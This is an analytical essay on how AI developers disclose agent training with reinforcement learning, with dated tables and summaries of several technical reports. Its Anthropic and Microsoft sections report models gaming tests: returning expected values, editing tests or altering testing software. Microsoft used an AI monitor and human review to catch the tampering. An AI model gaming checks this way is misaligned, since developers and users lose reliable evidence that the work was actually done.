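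The reinforcement learning fits the strict definition of agent training, but it didn't help much. People preferred the resulting answers to those of the imitation-trained model 58% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. With rejection sampling from 64 attempts instead, the figure was 68%. Adding reinforcement learning to rejection sampling brought no significant benefit, so the team left it out of its best system. Nakano and colleagues suggest that rejection sampling helped because the web is unpredictable, and a system with many attempts can visit more sites and judge what it found with hindsight.

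Also, 15 of every 16 reinforcement learning episodes were single replies with no browsing. After each full episode, the team added 15 in which the model only wrote an answer from references it had already collected. This roughly doubled the efficiency of the training.

WebGPT remained a research prototype, so it doesn't satisfy even the weakest version of the forecast, which requires a released model. It also wasn't OpenAI's first attempt at an agent. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's latest agent brings its long-standing 2017 vision for advanced AI capabilities*, the company's later computer-use work goes back to a 2017 paper, *World of Bits*, which found that supervised and reinforcement learning gave adequate results but that agents still performed far worse than people.

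OpenAI added tool use to its main models on 13 June 2023. *Function calling and other API updates* (2023) says the company fine-tuned new versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo "to both detect when a function needs to be called" and write the call in the right format. For example, a developer might describe a function that looks up the weather. When a user asks about the weather in Boston, the model outputs the function's name with "Boston" filled in, and the developer's program runs it. The announcement describes training the model to make this one call, but does not mention training it to use the function's result or rewarding it for answering the user's question correctly.

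Anyone who predicted after June 2023 that developers would "train models to use tools" was describing something OpenAI already did. By then it had tried rewarding a model for the outcome of many steps, and it sold models with some training in tool use. It had not combined the two in a model that customers could use, so forecasters could still be right or wrong about whether that would happen.

### Three rungs of disclosure

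Developers make three kinds of statement about agents: marketing, claims about capability, and descriptions of training. OpenAI's announcement of o3 and o4-mini contains all three. OpenAI calls the release "a step toward a more agentic ChatGPT", says the models can "agentically use and combine every tool within ChatGPT", and states that it trained both models to use tools through reinforcement learning.

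Developers' statements can be ranked by how strongly they suggest that a model was trained to be an agent. Marketing is the weakest evidence, because a company can honestly market almost any model as built for agents. A capability claim is more informative, but it could be true of a model that learned to reason in single replies and then received a good scaffold. The strongest evidence is a developer's report that it used reinforcement learning on tool use or on multi-step tasks.

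Some statements come close to describing agent training but omit parts of it. OpenAI's announcement of function calling, for example, describes training for tool use but mentions neither multiple steps nor rewards for outcomes. The label "training, incomplete" fits such statements better than "capability" because they give a grader some information about the weights.

The rungs measure what a company has disclosed, which may be very different from what it has done.

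### OpenAI's specialised agents

The first OpenAI products to reach the training rung were side products. OpenAI released Operator on 23 January 2025 as a research preview for Pro subscribers in the United States. It ran on a separate model built on GPT-4o and controlled a web browser by looking at screenshots and moving a virtual mouse. According to OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025), supervised learning taught the model to read screens and click accurately, while reinforcement learning taught it "reasoning, error correction, and the ability to adapt to unexpected events". The training data included demonstrations by human trainers. Correcting an error takes at least two steps, so the training must have covered more than single clicks.

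OpenAI's *Computer-Using Agent* (2025), the technical announcement of the same model, provides further evidence. It reports that the model succeeded in only four of ten attempts at a text-formatting task in an online HTML editor. OpenAI explains that the model struggles with interfaces that "it hasn't interacted much with during training". That wording suggests that the model operated other interfaces during training and did not learn only from recordings of people using them.

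Deep research, which searches the web and writes a report with citations, followed in early February. Verdict's *OpenAI launches AI research agent for ChatGPT* (2025) described it as running on a version of o3, which OpenAI had not yet released. OpenAI's *Introducing deep research* (2025) attributes the product to "end-to-end reinforcement learning on hard browsing and reasoning tasks". Elsewhere OpenAI says that the tasks required a browser and Python, and that it used the same methods as for o1, its first reasoning model.

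OpenAI's *Deep research system card* (2025) gives the company's clearest published account of agent training for any of these products. According to the card, the model learned through reinforcement learning on browsing tasks to search, click, scroll, interpret files, run Python in an isolated workspace, and reason across many websites. OpenAI says the reward came from a reasoning model that graded each response against a known correct answer or, for more open-ended tasks, a scoring rubric.

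Deep research's design closely resembles WebGPT's. In both, a model browses for many steps and receives a score for its final answer. But WebGPT's grader predicted which answer people would prefer, whereas deep research's grader compared the response with a known answer or a rubric. Deep research also started from a far stronger model that could already reason at length. OpenAI has not published an experiment that separates the effects of these two changes, so outsiders can't tell how much each contributed.

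OpenAI also applied the approach to software. When it announced its coding agent Codex in May 2025, it said the underlying model, codex-1, was a version of o3 trained with reinforcement learning on real coding tasks in a variety of environments. The model could run tests repeatedly until they passed.

Statements about later side products are less informative, and one is easy to misread. On 23 May 2025, OpenAI (2025) replaced the GPT-4o-based model in Operator with one based on o3, though API customers kept the old one. In the accompanying card, OpenAI says it used "the same datasets and techniques" as for the earlier model to train the new one against product-specific risks, such as malicious instructions hidden in web pages. Out of context, the quoted phrase could be mistaken for a description of how the new model learned to operate a browser.

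ChatGPT agent, released in July 2025, combined the abilities of Operator and deep research with a command line. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) introduces it as a "new agentic model in the same family as OpenAI o3". That phrase doesn't describe how the model was trained. It is reasonable to infer that the model inherited its predecessors' training, but the evidence for this comes from the predecessors' documents.

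### o3 and the main models that followed

OpenAI first made the training statement about a main model with o3, on 16 April 2025. It added that it had increased reinforcement learning by another order of magnitude, in both training compute and the amount of reasoning the model does when it answers, and still saw clear gains. The figure covers all the reinforcement learning, including mathematics problems that the model answers in a single reply. OpenAI did not publish how much of this was agent training, so the figure does not establish a tenfold increase in agent training.

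A careless grader could also get the date wrong. OpenAI's safety website lists the system card for o3 and o4-mini as "Published March 1, 2024", more than thirteen months before the company launched the models. Anyone who collects dates from the site automatically would date o3 to early 2024 and count some missed forecasts as correct. The launch announcement has the right date.

In the card's section on training, OpenAI writes that its reasoning models "are trained to reason through reinforcement learning" but does not mention their training with tools. OpenAI used the same wording in its card for GPT-5 and again in 2026 for GPT-5.6.

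OpenAI reuses this paragraph from card to card with small changes, so if the GPT-5.6 version omits tool training, a grader can infer almost nothing about GPT-5.6 from that. The o3 version omitted tool training, which o3 definitely had. The paragraph would probably read the same whether agent tasks took up 1% of the reinforcement learning or 90%.

OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a regulatory filing, describes the data used to train the model, which OpenAI placed on the EU market on 3 September 2026. The text alone came to more than 10 trillion tokens. The sources included public datasets, pages gathered by OpenAI's web crawler, material from partners, and synthetic data from GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6. The summary mentions neither reinforcement learning nor training environments. Its headings cover where the data came from and how the company filtered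 it, so a developer could complete them fully without explaining what it rewarded the model for.

Two entries in OpenAI's summary are possible signs of agent training. The company worked with experienced professionals to create data "representing real-world knowledge work". It also says it may train on people's interactions with Codex, subject to their privacy settings. A Codex session is a trajectory, with commands, outputs and corrections from the user. OpenAI could add these records to mid-training as text to predict, train the model to imitate the successful ones, or turn the users' requests into new tasks with tests attached. The summary doesn't show which of these OpenAI did, and mid-training on the records would not count as agent training in the strict sense.

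In its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI credits the model's better alignment to improvements that range from the composition of the pretraining data to "our grading during reinforcement learning". So OpenAI used reinforcement learning and changed how it graded the model's output, but it doesn't name the tasks in that passage.

A useful card would specify which kinds of task the reinforcement learning included, whether the model could issue several commands, which software it controlled and how the developer scored the results. OpenAI covered nearly all of this for deep research in two short paragraphs, which shows that a company can disclose the basics without revealing what competitors would want most, such as the tasks themselves.

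### Anthropic, Google and xAI

Anthropic's October 2024 description of how it taught Claude to use a computer belongs under "training, incomplete", because the company did not say whether the model learned from its own attempts.

Anthropic's February 2025 system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet comes closer, again in a passage about failure. Anthropic reported that the model sometimes wrote code that simply returned the values a test expected, or changed the test itself, usually after several failed attempts to solve the problem properly. Anthropic attributed this to reward hacking during reinforcement learning, meaning the model had learned to get a high score without doing the task. Anthropic must therefore have rewarded Claude for passing tests.

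It is harder to establish whether those training tasks had several steps. A model could learn to return the values a test expects by writing single replies that a program then checks. It is less likely to learn to change the test that way, because it would need access to the project's files. Multi-step training is the more natural explanation, but a cautious grader would still call the statement incomplete.

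Google marketed Gemini 2.0 in December 2024 as "our new AI model for the agentic era", a clear example of the marketing rung. Its mid-2025 technical report on Gemini 2.5 is much more useful. There Google describes devoting more compute to reinforcement learning and training the model in more varied and complex environments, including some that required multi-step actions and tool use. That puts Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google's main model at the time, on the training rung.

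The later model card for Gemini 3 Pro is vaguer than the technical report on the older model, but it seems unlikely that Google stopped training its models with tools between the two. The difference is more plausibly due to format, since a technical report has room for methods and a model card follows a template. A grader who reads only the newest document would reach a weaker verdict than one who also reads the earlier ones.

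xAI made its statement in the launch announcement for Grok 4, in July 2025. It reported training the model with reinforcement learning to use tools such as a code interpreter and web browsing, and described the model choosing its own search queries. Two months later it gave a similar account of Grok 4 Fast, a cheaper model. For xAI, as for OpenAI, the announcement aimed at customers contains the sentence that matters.

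### The dated record

The table sets out the main statements in order of release, with specialised products marked "side".

| Release | Developer and model | Disclosure about training | Status | Rung |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2021 (paper) | OpenAI, WebGPT (Nakano and colleagues) | Imitation of people browsing; reinforcement learning also tried | Prototype | Training |
| 13 June 2023 | OpenAI, GPT-4 with function calling | Fine-tuned to detect when to call a function and to format the call | Main | Training, incomplete |
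| 22 October 2024 | Anthropic, upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Trained on a few pieces of simple software | Main | Training, incomplete |
| December 2024 | Google, Gemini 2.0 Flash | "Our new AI model for the agentic era" | Main | Marketing |
| 23 January 2025 | OpenAI, Operator | Supervised and reinforcement learning on computer use | Side | Training |
| February 2025 | OpenAI, deep research | Reinforcement learning on browsing tasks | Side | Training |
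| February 2025 | Anthropic, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Reinforcement learning led it to cheat on software tests | Main | Training, incomplete |
| 16 April 2025 | OpenAI, o3 | Trained "to use tools through reinforcement learning" | Main | Training |
| May 2025 | OpenAI, codex-1 | Reinforcement learning on real coding tasks | Side | Training |
| June 2025 | Google, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Reinforcement learning with multi-step actions and tool use | Main | Training |
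| July 2025 | xAI, Grok 4 | Reinforcement learning to use tools | Main | Training |
| July 2025 | OpenAI, ChatGPT agent | "New agentic model in the same family as OpenAI o3" | Side | Marketing |
| August 2025 | OpenAI, GPT-5 | Trained "to reason through reinforcement learning" | Main | None (tools not mentioned) |
| November 2025 | Google, Gemini 3 Pro | "Multi-step reasoning, problem-solving and theorem-proving data" | Main | Training, incomplete |
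| 2026 | OpenAI, GPT-5.6 | Same wording as for GPT-5 | Main | None (tools not mentioned) |
| 3 September 2026 | OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | Changes to "our grading during reinforcement learning" | Main | None (tools not mentioned) |

o3 in April, Gemini 2.5 Pro in June and Grok 4 in July are enough to resolve the sample question Yes, more than five months before its deadline. Anthropic's incomplete statements don't affect the result.

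The verdict depends on inferring, for Grok 4 as for o3, that the training tasks allowed more than one command. An arbiter who required an explicit statement of this would confirm only Google, and the question would be void.

The 2025 and 2026 entries also show that later statements aren't necessarily stronger than earlier ones. Most of the explicit statements about main models date from the few months when training models to use tools was new and worth advertising. Once every competitor does it, a company has less reason to mention it at a launch.

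### A survey that fills in the blanks

Second-hand accounts can look much more complete than this. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (Srivastava and Aggarwal, 2025), which an Association for Computing Machinery journal accepted in June 2026, describes the training of several closed models in detail. Srivastava and Aggarwal write that OpenAI trained a "reward head" for GPT-4o on thousands of function-calling records supplied by developers, and that Google rewarded Gemini 2.0 Flash for sequences of tool commands that kept delays short and answers accurate. They credit Claude 3.5 Sonnet's computer use to policy-gradient methods, the family of reinforcement learning methods that includes GRPO.

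If all this were right, three developers would have trained main models with reinforcement learning on tool use by the end of 2024. GPT-4o came out in May 2024, eleven months before o3. A forecast of the change "by the end of 2024" would then be correct instead of narrowly wrong.

Srivastava and Aggarwal's source for the claim about Claude doesn't support it. They cite Anthropic's June 2024 announcement of the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic released computer use in October 2024, as Tech.co's *OpenAI Debuts Advanced New “Operator” Feature* also reports, so the June announcement can't explain how the company trained it. They also write that computer use let Claude solve "64% of agentic coding tasks that earlier Claude versions were unable to complete". In the June announcement, 64% is Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score on an internal coding test that didn't involve controlling a screen. The older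 Claude 3 Opus scored 38% on the same test, so an earlier version could complete many of those tasks.

The survey's sources for its other claims are similarly weak. It cites a paper on structured output by researchers outside Google for the claim that Gemini was rewarded for correctly formatted output. It cites another group's public code repository for the claim that OpenAI and Google tested "self-rewarding" methods on tool use in o1, o3 and Gemini Flash. Its source for GPT-4o's reward head is a system card mostly about safety tests. OpenAI also told API customers in June 2023 that it would not train on their data, which makes it less likely that developers supplied a large number of function-calling records, though volunteers or contractors could have.

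OpenAI published its training method for the original Codex model, from 2021, so readers can check the survey's account of it. Srivastava and Aggarwal write that OpenAI improved the model by reinforcement learning that rewarded programs for passing hidden tests. OpenAI's paper describes fine-tuning on public code from GitHub, with no reinforcement learning. A grader who trusted the survey would date this kind of training years too early.

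Some of the survey's claims may still be true. Anthropic could well have used policy gradients to teach Claude to operate a computer, and many people in the field would guess that it did. Publication in a journal doesn't make such a guess evidence, so the sample question accepts only the developer's own statements. A grader can still use a survey to find primary documents.

### Did tool training start to work in late 2024?

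Vladimir Nesov, who comments on AI training and hardware, wrote in a 2025 online discussion that reinforcement learning with tools began to work only in late 2024, and that o3 was the first proper example of a reasoning model that uses tools. He was answering someone who found it suspicious that agents were still so weak after years of talk about them. He said the older methods had failed and the current one was new. Developers were only beginning to build training environments in large numbers, so he expected the models of 2026 to give a first reasonable view of the method's limits and those of 2027 to give a clear one.

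The record supports him on the older methods. By 2021 OpenAI had tried using reinforcement learning to train a model to use a browser, but this helped less than having the model make many attempts and keeping the best one. It is therefore more accurate to say that this kind of training began to work in late 2024 than that it began then.

None of the developers' statements gives training dates, so we have to infer the timing from the releases. Before launching Operator on 23 January 2025, OpenAI tested it adversarially in-house, added safeguards, and then had outside testers in twenty countries try to get around them, according to its system card, so it almost certainly did most of the training in 2024. Deep research came out less than two weeks after Operator and needed its own training on browsing tasks, which probably also took place in late 2024 or at the very start of 2025. OpenAI had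 previewed o3 itself in December 2024, but that doesn't establish that the December version had already been trained with tools.

His choice of o3 as the first proper example is more open to dispute. Deep research came out about ten weeks earlier, but it ran on a version of o3, so it hardly counts against him. Operator is a stronger candidate. It was on sale twelve weeks before o3, had reinforcement learning on computer tasks, and reasoned in words between actions, but it was unreliable. OpenAI reported a success rate of 38.1% on OSWorld, a test of operating a full computer, against 22.0% for the previous best system and 72.4% for people. When OpenAI gave the model 100 typical requests without safeguards, it made 13 errors that caused some nuisance, five of them hard to reverse or potentially severe. Four months after launching Operator, OpenAI replaced its model with one based on o3.

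Among main models, the strongest rival to o3 is Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out about two months earlier. Another participant in the discussion suspected that developers had already done a lot of explicit agent training on programming, and Claude's habit of changing tests fits that suspicion. If Anthropic's training tasks let Claude edit files and rerun the tests, a main model with agent training was on sale in February 2025. Anthropic's October 2024 model could move that date earlier if it learned from its own attempts. Either finding would mean Nesov was wrong about which model was first, though his date of "late 2024" would still hold.

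Going by explicit statements alone, o3 is still the first main model to reach the training rung. This makes a forecast with a deadline at the end of 2024 hard to judge. OpenAI had very probably started the training by then, but it did not release o3 until three and a half months later.

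## Reading the technical reports that describe agent training in detail

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI disclose only brief details of their training methods. Other developers publish long technical reports that explain how they built the tasks, what they rewarded and whether the training helped. Some of the fullest reports come from Microsoft and four Chinese companies: Moonshot AI, Zhipu AI, DeepSeek and the food-delivery company Meituan. The Chinese companies also released their models' weights, so anyone can download and test the models.

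None of the five developers is on the sample question's list, so their reports can't change that question's result. But if a grader's list of major developers includes any of the five, that developer's report confirms the weakest version of the forecast, that at least one major developer trains a released model on agent tasks. The reports also give some basis for guessing what the more secretive companies do.

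### One pipeline, from tools to finished model

Meituan gives an unusually complete account in its *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* (2026), which covers a model with 560 billion weights.

Agent data enters training before any reinforcement learning. Meituan's team observed that ordinary text contains very few records of anyone using tools over many steps, and that a model unfamiliar with such records explores inefficiently once reinforcement learning starts. So the team created records and added them to mid-training, a stage that isn't agent training under the strict definition. To make some of them, the pipeline took passages that describe a procedure from tutorials and similar texts, defined software tools to match the steps, and rewrote each passage as an exchange in which an agent calls those tools. Other records came from small Python programs, where the team could run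 the commands and check the result.

Reinforcement learning requires workspaces that respond to the model. Meituan's pipeline starts with a short description of a domain and generates a set of tools, a database for them to act on, and the code that connects the two. It tests the code automatically, and a debugging agent helps repair it. More than 95% of the designs became working tools. The team built over 20 domains, each with more than 60 tools.

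The tools depend on one another. In a hypothetical travel domain, the tool that books a seat needs a flight number, which only the search tool can supply. The pipeline stores these dependencies as a graph and uses it to create tasks. It picks a chain of tools that can run in order and fills the database with the entries the chain needs. Then it generates a request that the chain would satisfy, a profile of the user who makes it, and a rubric for grading the outcome. Because the pipeline picks the chain before it generates the request, the team knows that every task has a solution.

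A task that offered only the necessary tools would be too easy, so the pipeline adds others until the environment has at least 20. It adds a tool only when everything the tool depends on is already in place. Adding tools at random could make the database inconsistent and cause a valid command to fail, and training would then penalize the model for a correct solution. The rubric also has to accept any solution that works, including ones the pipeline didn't plan, so the team put each rubric through several rounds of checks.

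The model first learned by imitating good attempts, and only later from its own. The team generated trajectories for the tool-use tasks and kept only those that reached the right final state. Even a successful attempt can contain bad steps, such as a command in the wrong format. The team left these steps in the context but masked them out of the loss, so the model learned what to do after a failed command without learning to issue one. For search tasks, the team kept a trajectory only if the model had reached the correct answer and checked every condition in the question, which excluded lucky guesses.

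The team then uses reinforcement learning, which compares several attempts at each task, much as in the example of the eight attempts at one bug. The reward depends mainly on the outcome. The team starts with easier tasks and gives more attempts to tasks with low success rates.

Attempts finish at very different times, because some need many more commands than others and tools can be slow to respond. If the system waited for every attempt in a batch before updating the weights, much of the hardware would sit idle. Meituan's system sends each attempt for training as soon as it is complete and lets unfinished ones continue on an older version of the model. This made training two to four times faster, but the model learns partly from attempts made by a slightly outdated version. The system can run up to 32,000 environments at once on about 400 machines.

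Late in the process, the team deliberately makes the environments less reliable. Simulated users become vague or inconsistent, and tools fail or return only part of an answer. The disturbances grow as the model learns to cope with them, but they never make a task impossible.

Meituan trains separate expert models for different domains and merges them into one general model, using both the experts and their data. The usual ways to do this are averaging the experts' weights and training one model on the experts' outputs.

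The team also ran an ablation, an experiment that leaves out one ingredient to measure its effect. The scores below are percentages on two tests in which agents serve simulated users. Each test has a normal and a disturbed version.

| Test | After imitation | After reinforcement learning | After reinforcement learning with disturbances |
|---|---|---|---|
| VitaBench | 10.0 | 28.6 | 29.3 |
| VitaBench, disturbed | 6.3 | 13.3 | 20.5 |
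| τ²-Bench | 78.8 | 87.1 | 88.2 |
| τ²-Bench, disturbed | 58.8 | 62.2 | 67.1 |

The model in the first column had already imitated thousands of good trajectories, so the gain in the second column came from the later training on outcomes. The VitaBench score almost tripled. However, that training also used more computing power, and further imitation might have produced some of the same gain. The comparison between the last two columns is fairer because both models went through reinforcement learning. Training with disturbances did not lower scores on the normal tests, and it added 7 points on disturbed VitaBench and 5 on disturbed τ²-Bench.

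A good part of another Meituan result comes from the scaffold around the model rather than from its weights. On BrowseComp, which tests finding obscure facts on the web, the model's score rose from 55.8% to 73.1% as the team gave it more computing power at test time and managed its context. When the record of an attempt passed 80,000 tokens, the model summarized the earlier tool results, and after too many turns it started again from the original question. Meituan advertises the 73.1% figure.

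### How the other pipelines differ

Moonshot AI called its July 2025 model Kimi K2 "Open Agentic Intelligence". According to the *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025), the company collected more than 3,000 real tools from GitHub, generated over 20,000 more, and created thousands of agents with different instructions and sets of tools. Language models played the users, a simulator produced the tools' outputs, and an AI judge graded each trajectory against a rubric. Moonshot then trained Kimi K2 to imitate the trajectories that passed.

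Despite its scale, the tool-use training probably isn't agent training in the strict sense. Moonshot says that an earlier model and specialised in-house models generated the candidate replies for its fine-tuning data. If that includes the tool-use data, Kimi K2 was imitating other models' successes instead of learning from its own attempts. But Moonshot also turned real GitHub issues into software tasks with tests attached and used them for reinforcement learning. Its system could run over 10,000 isolated workspaces at once, and could pause a long attempt and resume it in the next round. A grader should count Kimi K2 as trained to be an agent because of the software tasks.

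Zhipu AI's *GLM-4.5* (2025) describes a model trained on agent data in mid-training as well as post-training. The company trained three expert models, for reasoning, agents and general chat, and then trained a single model on millions of samples of their output. It also changed the format in which the model writes commands. In the common format, code inside a command needs an extra symbol before every quotation mark, which the model has to learn to produce. Zhipu's format lets the model write nearly all code without these extra symbols.

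Zhipu stated its next aim in the subtitle of *GLM-5* (2026), "from Vibe Coding to Agentic Engineering". Vibe coding is the casual use of AI to write software from loose instructions. The subtitle is marketing, like Google's "agentic era", so the evidence about Zhipu has to come from its account of how it trained the agent expert.

Alibaba followed a similar order for a specialised research agent. The *Tongyi DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025) describes mid-training on synthetic trajectories, then imitation, then reinforcement learning. After each round, the improved model generates better data for the next.

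DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes most clearly how a program can create tasks that are hard to solve but easy to check. An agent gathers data on a subject such as travel, stores it in a database and writes tools for querying it. It then writes a simple task, a solution that may use only those tools, and a function that checks the solution. If the solution fails the check, the agent revises the solution or the function until it passes. The agent then makes the task harder and repeats the process.

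One of the resulting tasks is to plan a three-day trip from Hangzhou without repeating a city, hotel, attraction or restaurant. The budget for the second day depends on the price of the hotel. If the hotel costs 800 yuan or more, the day's two restaurant meals must cost less than 350 yuan in total, both restaurants need at least four stars, and the attraction must cost less than 120 yuan. The rules are looser for cheaper hotels. Finding a plan that meets all the rules takes a long search, but a short program can check whether a given plan does. On a random sample of 50 such tasks, the model that had created them solved only 12% on the first try, and GPT-5, the best closed model, solved 62%.

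DeepSeek also did the most to test whether training on one kind of agent task helps with others. It started with a version of the model that had learned only by imitation, then trained it with reinforcement learning on the synthetic tasks alone. The model's scores rose substantially on τ²-Bench and on two tests that connect models to outside services. An earlier model that had reinforcement learning only in search and code environments showed no such improvement. The comparison is imperfect because the models differed, but it suggests that a developer could meet the strict definition by training only on software tasks and end up with a model that is no better at planning a trip.

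The table compares the five main reports. "Imitation" includes training the final model on the output of specialists.

| Report | Stages with agent data | Environments and tasks | How success is judged | Reported effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Kimi K2 Technical Report* | Imitation, reinforcement learning | Over 23,000 tools; tens of thousands of trajectories for imitation | Rubrics and an AI judge for imitation; tests for software | "Significant improvements" in tool use from the synthetic data |
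| *GLM-4.5* | Mid-training, imitation, reinforcement learning | Millions of samples for imitation, including reasoning and chat | For imitation, valid commands and the expected final state | Dropping the half of the prompts with the shortest responses improved mathematics and science by 2–4% |
| *DeepSeek-V3.2* | Imitation, reinforcement learning | 85,267 tasks, of which 4,417 use 1,827 synthetic environments | Mostly rules and tests applied to the outcome; rubrics for some search answers | Synthetic tasks raised scores on three tool-use tests |
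| *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* | Mid-training, imitation, reinforcement learning | Over 10,000 environments in more than 20 domains | Rubrics applied to the final state; tests for software | Reinforcement learning added 18.6 points on VitaBench and 8.3 on τ²-Bench |
| Microsoft AI | Imitation, reinforcement learning | 265,617 software environments; over 150 synthetic tool environments with 130,000 tasks | Tests, final state and AI judges | Science and mathematics tasks improved agent performance |

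The number of environments is a poor basis for ranking the developers, because the number of tasks per environment varies widely. Each of Meituan's synthetic tool-use environments has one task, while DeepSeek's synthetic environments average 2.4 tasks and Microsoft's almost 900. Meituan's figure of 32,000 and Moonshot's of 10,000 are counts of workspaces that can run at the same time, which may include many copies of the same one.

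The feature that a report emphasizes most may also be a small part of the training. DeepSeek's abstract presents its synthesis of agent tasks as a breakthrough, but tasks in fully synthetic environments make up only 5% of its agent tasks. Search tasks make up 59%, software tasks 29% and code interpreter tasks 7%. The search tasks have synthetic questions but use a real search engine.

Outsiders can't check most of this. *Mock Worlds, Real Skills* (2026), a study of how to train small agents, notes that DeepSeek, Meituan, Moonshot and others all describe synthetic data as central to their agent training, but that none of them released the data or explained in detail how they made it. Anyone can download the weights and test how good the models are, but they can't tell from the weights how much each training stage contributed.

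### Three specialists at Microsoft

Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1*, published in June 2026, describes a model that was trained to be an agent as one of several aims. The company trained three specialist models from the same base model, using the same basic algorithm but different tasks and rewards.

One specialist model learned science, mathematics and competitive programming. It answered each problem in a single reply, and a program or an AI judge compared the answer with the known one or ran tests on the code. Microsoft's collection held more than five million problems. This was the longest of the three training runs, and it counts as reasoning training under the strict definition.

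Microsoft trained another specialist in agentic coding and tool use. For the software tasks, it started with 102 million pull requests, which are proposed changes to projects on GitHub. It kept the 4.87 million that met its criteria and were linked to a reported issue. An AI agent built a working copy of the project for 2.08 million of these. In 745,452 cases, at least one test failed before the change and passed after it, so the test result could be used as a reward. After further checks, 265,617 remained, about one in 400 of the original pull requests. Microsoft also generated new problems for some of the projects that ran properly but had poor descriptions or tests.

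Microsoft then had to stop the model from cheating. Because the tasks came from public projects, the model could find the real fix on the internet or in the project's own history. It could also tamper with the tests. Microsoft restricted network access, deleted the history after the starting point, and restored the test files before marking. Some tricks still got through, such as altering the testing software itself, so Microsoft used an AI monitor to detect them, and people reviewed the cases it flagged.

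The remaining specialist was trained to be helpful and safe. Its rewards came from AI judges, a model of human preferences, and simple checks such as whether a reply stayed within a word limit. If a judge found that a reply broke the safety policy, the reply got the lowest possible reward, however good it was otherwise. Of the three runs, this one most resembles the training behind the original ChatGPT.

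To merge the specialists, Microsoft trained one model to imitate their outputs, in these proportions:

| Kind of data | Share of samples | Share of tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Science, mathematics and coding | 56% | 89% |
| Agent tasks | 11% | 9% |
| Helpfulness and safety | 33% | 2% |

A short round of reinforcement learning followed, mainly to improve safety and style and reduce unnecessary refusals. It included some science and coding problems because the model slowly got worse at complex reasoning without them.

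The percentages cover only the merger, not the much longer runs that produced the specialists, so they don't give the share of all post-training that went to agents. They do show that a forecast can be half right. The prediction that developers would stop training models mainly for conversation was right about Microsoft, at least in terms of tokens. But most of the share that conversation lost went to reasoning, and much less went to agent tasks.

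Training on single-reply problems can also improve agents. Microsoft trained its agent specialist on a mixture of agent tasks and science problems, and found that the science problems made training more stable and improved the model's software work and tool use. The agent tasks neither helped nor harmed its performance on science problems. So a developer that wants better agents has a good reason to spend part of its training budget on single-reply problems, and a grader who counts only agent tasks will miss that part.

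Microsoft's approach also casts doubt on whether agent data in mid-training is necessary. Meituan argued that a model needs to be trained on agent trajectories before reinforcement learning begins. Microsoft started its training runs from a model that had never been trained on reasoning traces, and it used no text generated by language models in pretraining. MAI-Thinking-1 still solved 73.5% of SWE-Bench Verified, close to DeepSeek-V3.2's 73.1%. Early agent data may save computing power, but its absence from mid-training is weak evidence that a developer did no agent training later.

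The developers largely agree on trying to avoid tasks on which every attempt passes or every attempt fails. DeepSeek discarded any synthetic task that its model could not solve in 100 attempts. Microsoft makes 16 attempts at a task and continues to a full group of 128 only if between 5% and 80% of them succeed. If the model solves a task 2% of the time, the chance of at least one success in 16 attempts is 1 − 0.98¹⁶, or 28%. Microsoft would therefore abandon that task early about three times in four, saving more than a hundred attempts each time.

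These models are no longer the best of their kind. Microsoft's own comparison lists Kimi K2.6 at 80.2% on SWE-Bench Verified and DeepSeek V4 at 80.6%. Some of the newest research aims at office work. *Agent-R²* (November 2026) presents a pipeline that finds descriptions of real workflows on the web and works out which files each one needs and what it should produce. It then searches for suitable real files that are public and builds a synthetic task around them, with a rubric and a reference answer.

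### Inferring what closed developers do

All five developers give their models agent training. Does that make it likely that a company that publishes much less does the same?

OpenAI's staff can read DeepSeek's published reports, but DeepSeek's staff can't read OpenAI's internal documents, so a closed developer can know at least as much about training methods as an open one. Companies do adopt each other's techniques. Microsoft modified DeepSeek's GRPO for its training objective and based its synthetic tool environments on published research. Zhipu, DeepSeek, Meituan and Microsoft all train specialist models and then merge them. Microsoft did so without training on the outputs of other companies' models, so copying a rival's model can't explain why its approach is similar.

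Researchers also change employers and take their knowledge with them, so a leading company is unlikely to go years without learning about an important method. But this is only weak evidence of how it trained any particular model.

Competition is a better reason to infer that closed developers also do agent training. Closed models usually beat open ones on the same agent tests. In DeepSeek's comparison from late 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 77.2% of SWE-Bench Verified, four points more than DeepSeek-V3.2. GPT-5 scored 50.9% on MCP-Mark, a test of work with outside services, against 38.0% for DeepSeek-V3.2. A closed developer that did no agent training would have had to beat its rivals without using a method that they had found to work. OpenAI, Google and xAI have all said that they do agent training, which is consistent with the inference.

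Laplace's rule of succession turns this into a rough probability. If k of n cases so far have some property, the probability that the next case has it too is (k + 1)/(n + 2). With five cases out of five, that is 6/7, or about 86%. The rule assumes that the next developer resembles the previous five, and there are several reasons to doubt that.

The five developers chose to publish, and a company that is proud of its agent training is more likely to write about it. Open and closed developers also differ in budget and data. DeepSeek writes that open developers have put too little computing power into post-training, and that this is one reason closed models have pulled ahead on complex tasks. DeepSeek took none of the prompts for its search and coding tasks from real users, whereas OpenAI may train on people's sessions with Codex. A company whose chatbot has hundreds of millions of users also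 has more reason to keep spending on conversation.

These objections make it hard to guess how a closed developer trains its models as agents and how much of this training it does, but they are weaker reasons to think it does none. A larger budget and a supply of real tasks both make agent training easier. The inference therefore supports the claim that most major developers do some agent training for their main models. It gives much weaker support to the claim that agent tasks are the largest part of post-training, which wasn't clearly true even at Microsoft.

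Some open agent training also depends on closed models, so the cases are not fully independent. *OpenForgeRL* (2026) used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 to propose tasks, build mock websites and tools, and write the programs that grade the results. Open models then attempted the tasks. This dependence could explain why open and closed agents behave alike even if their developers train them differently. It also shows that by 2026 Anthropic had a model that could build agent training environments, so a shortage of environments can hardly have held the company back.

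Of the four companies in the sample question, only Anthropic has made no explicit statement, so the inference matters most there. Microsoft's multi-step software training ran into the same tampering with tests that Anthropic reported in Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which strengthens the case that Anthropic did agent training. A forecaster could reasonably put the probability that it did well above 86%, but under the sample question's rules a grader still has to mark the company "undecided".

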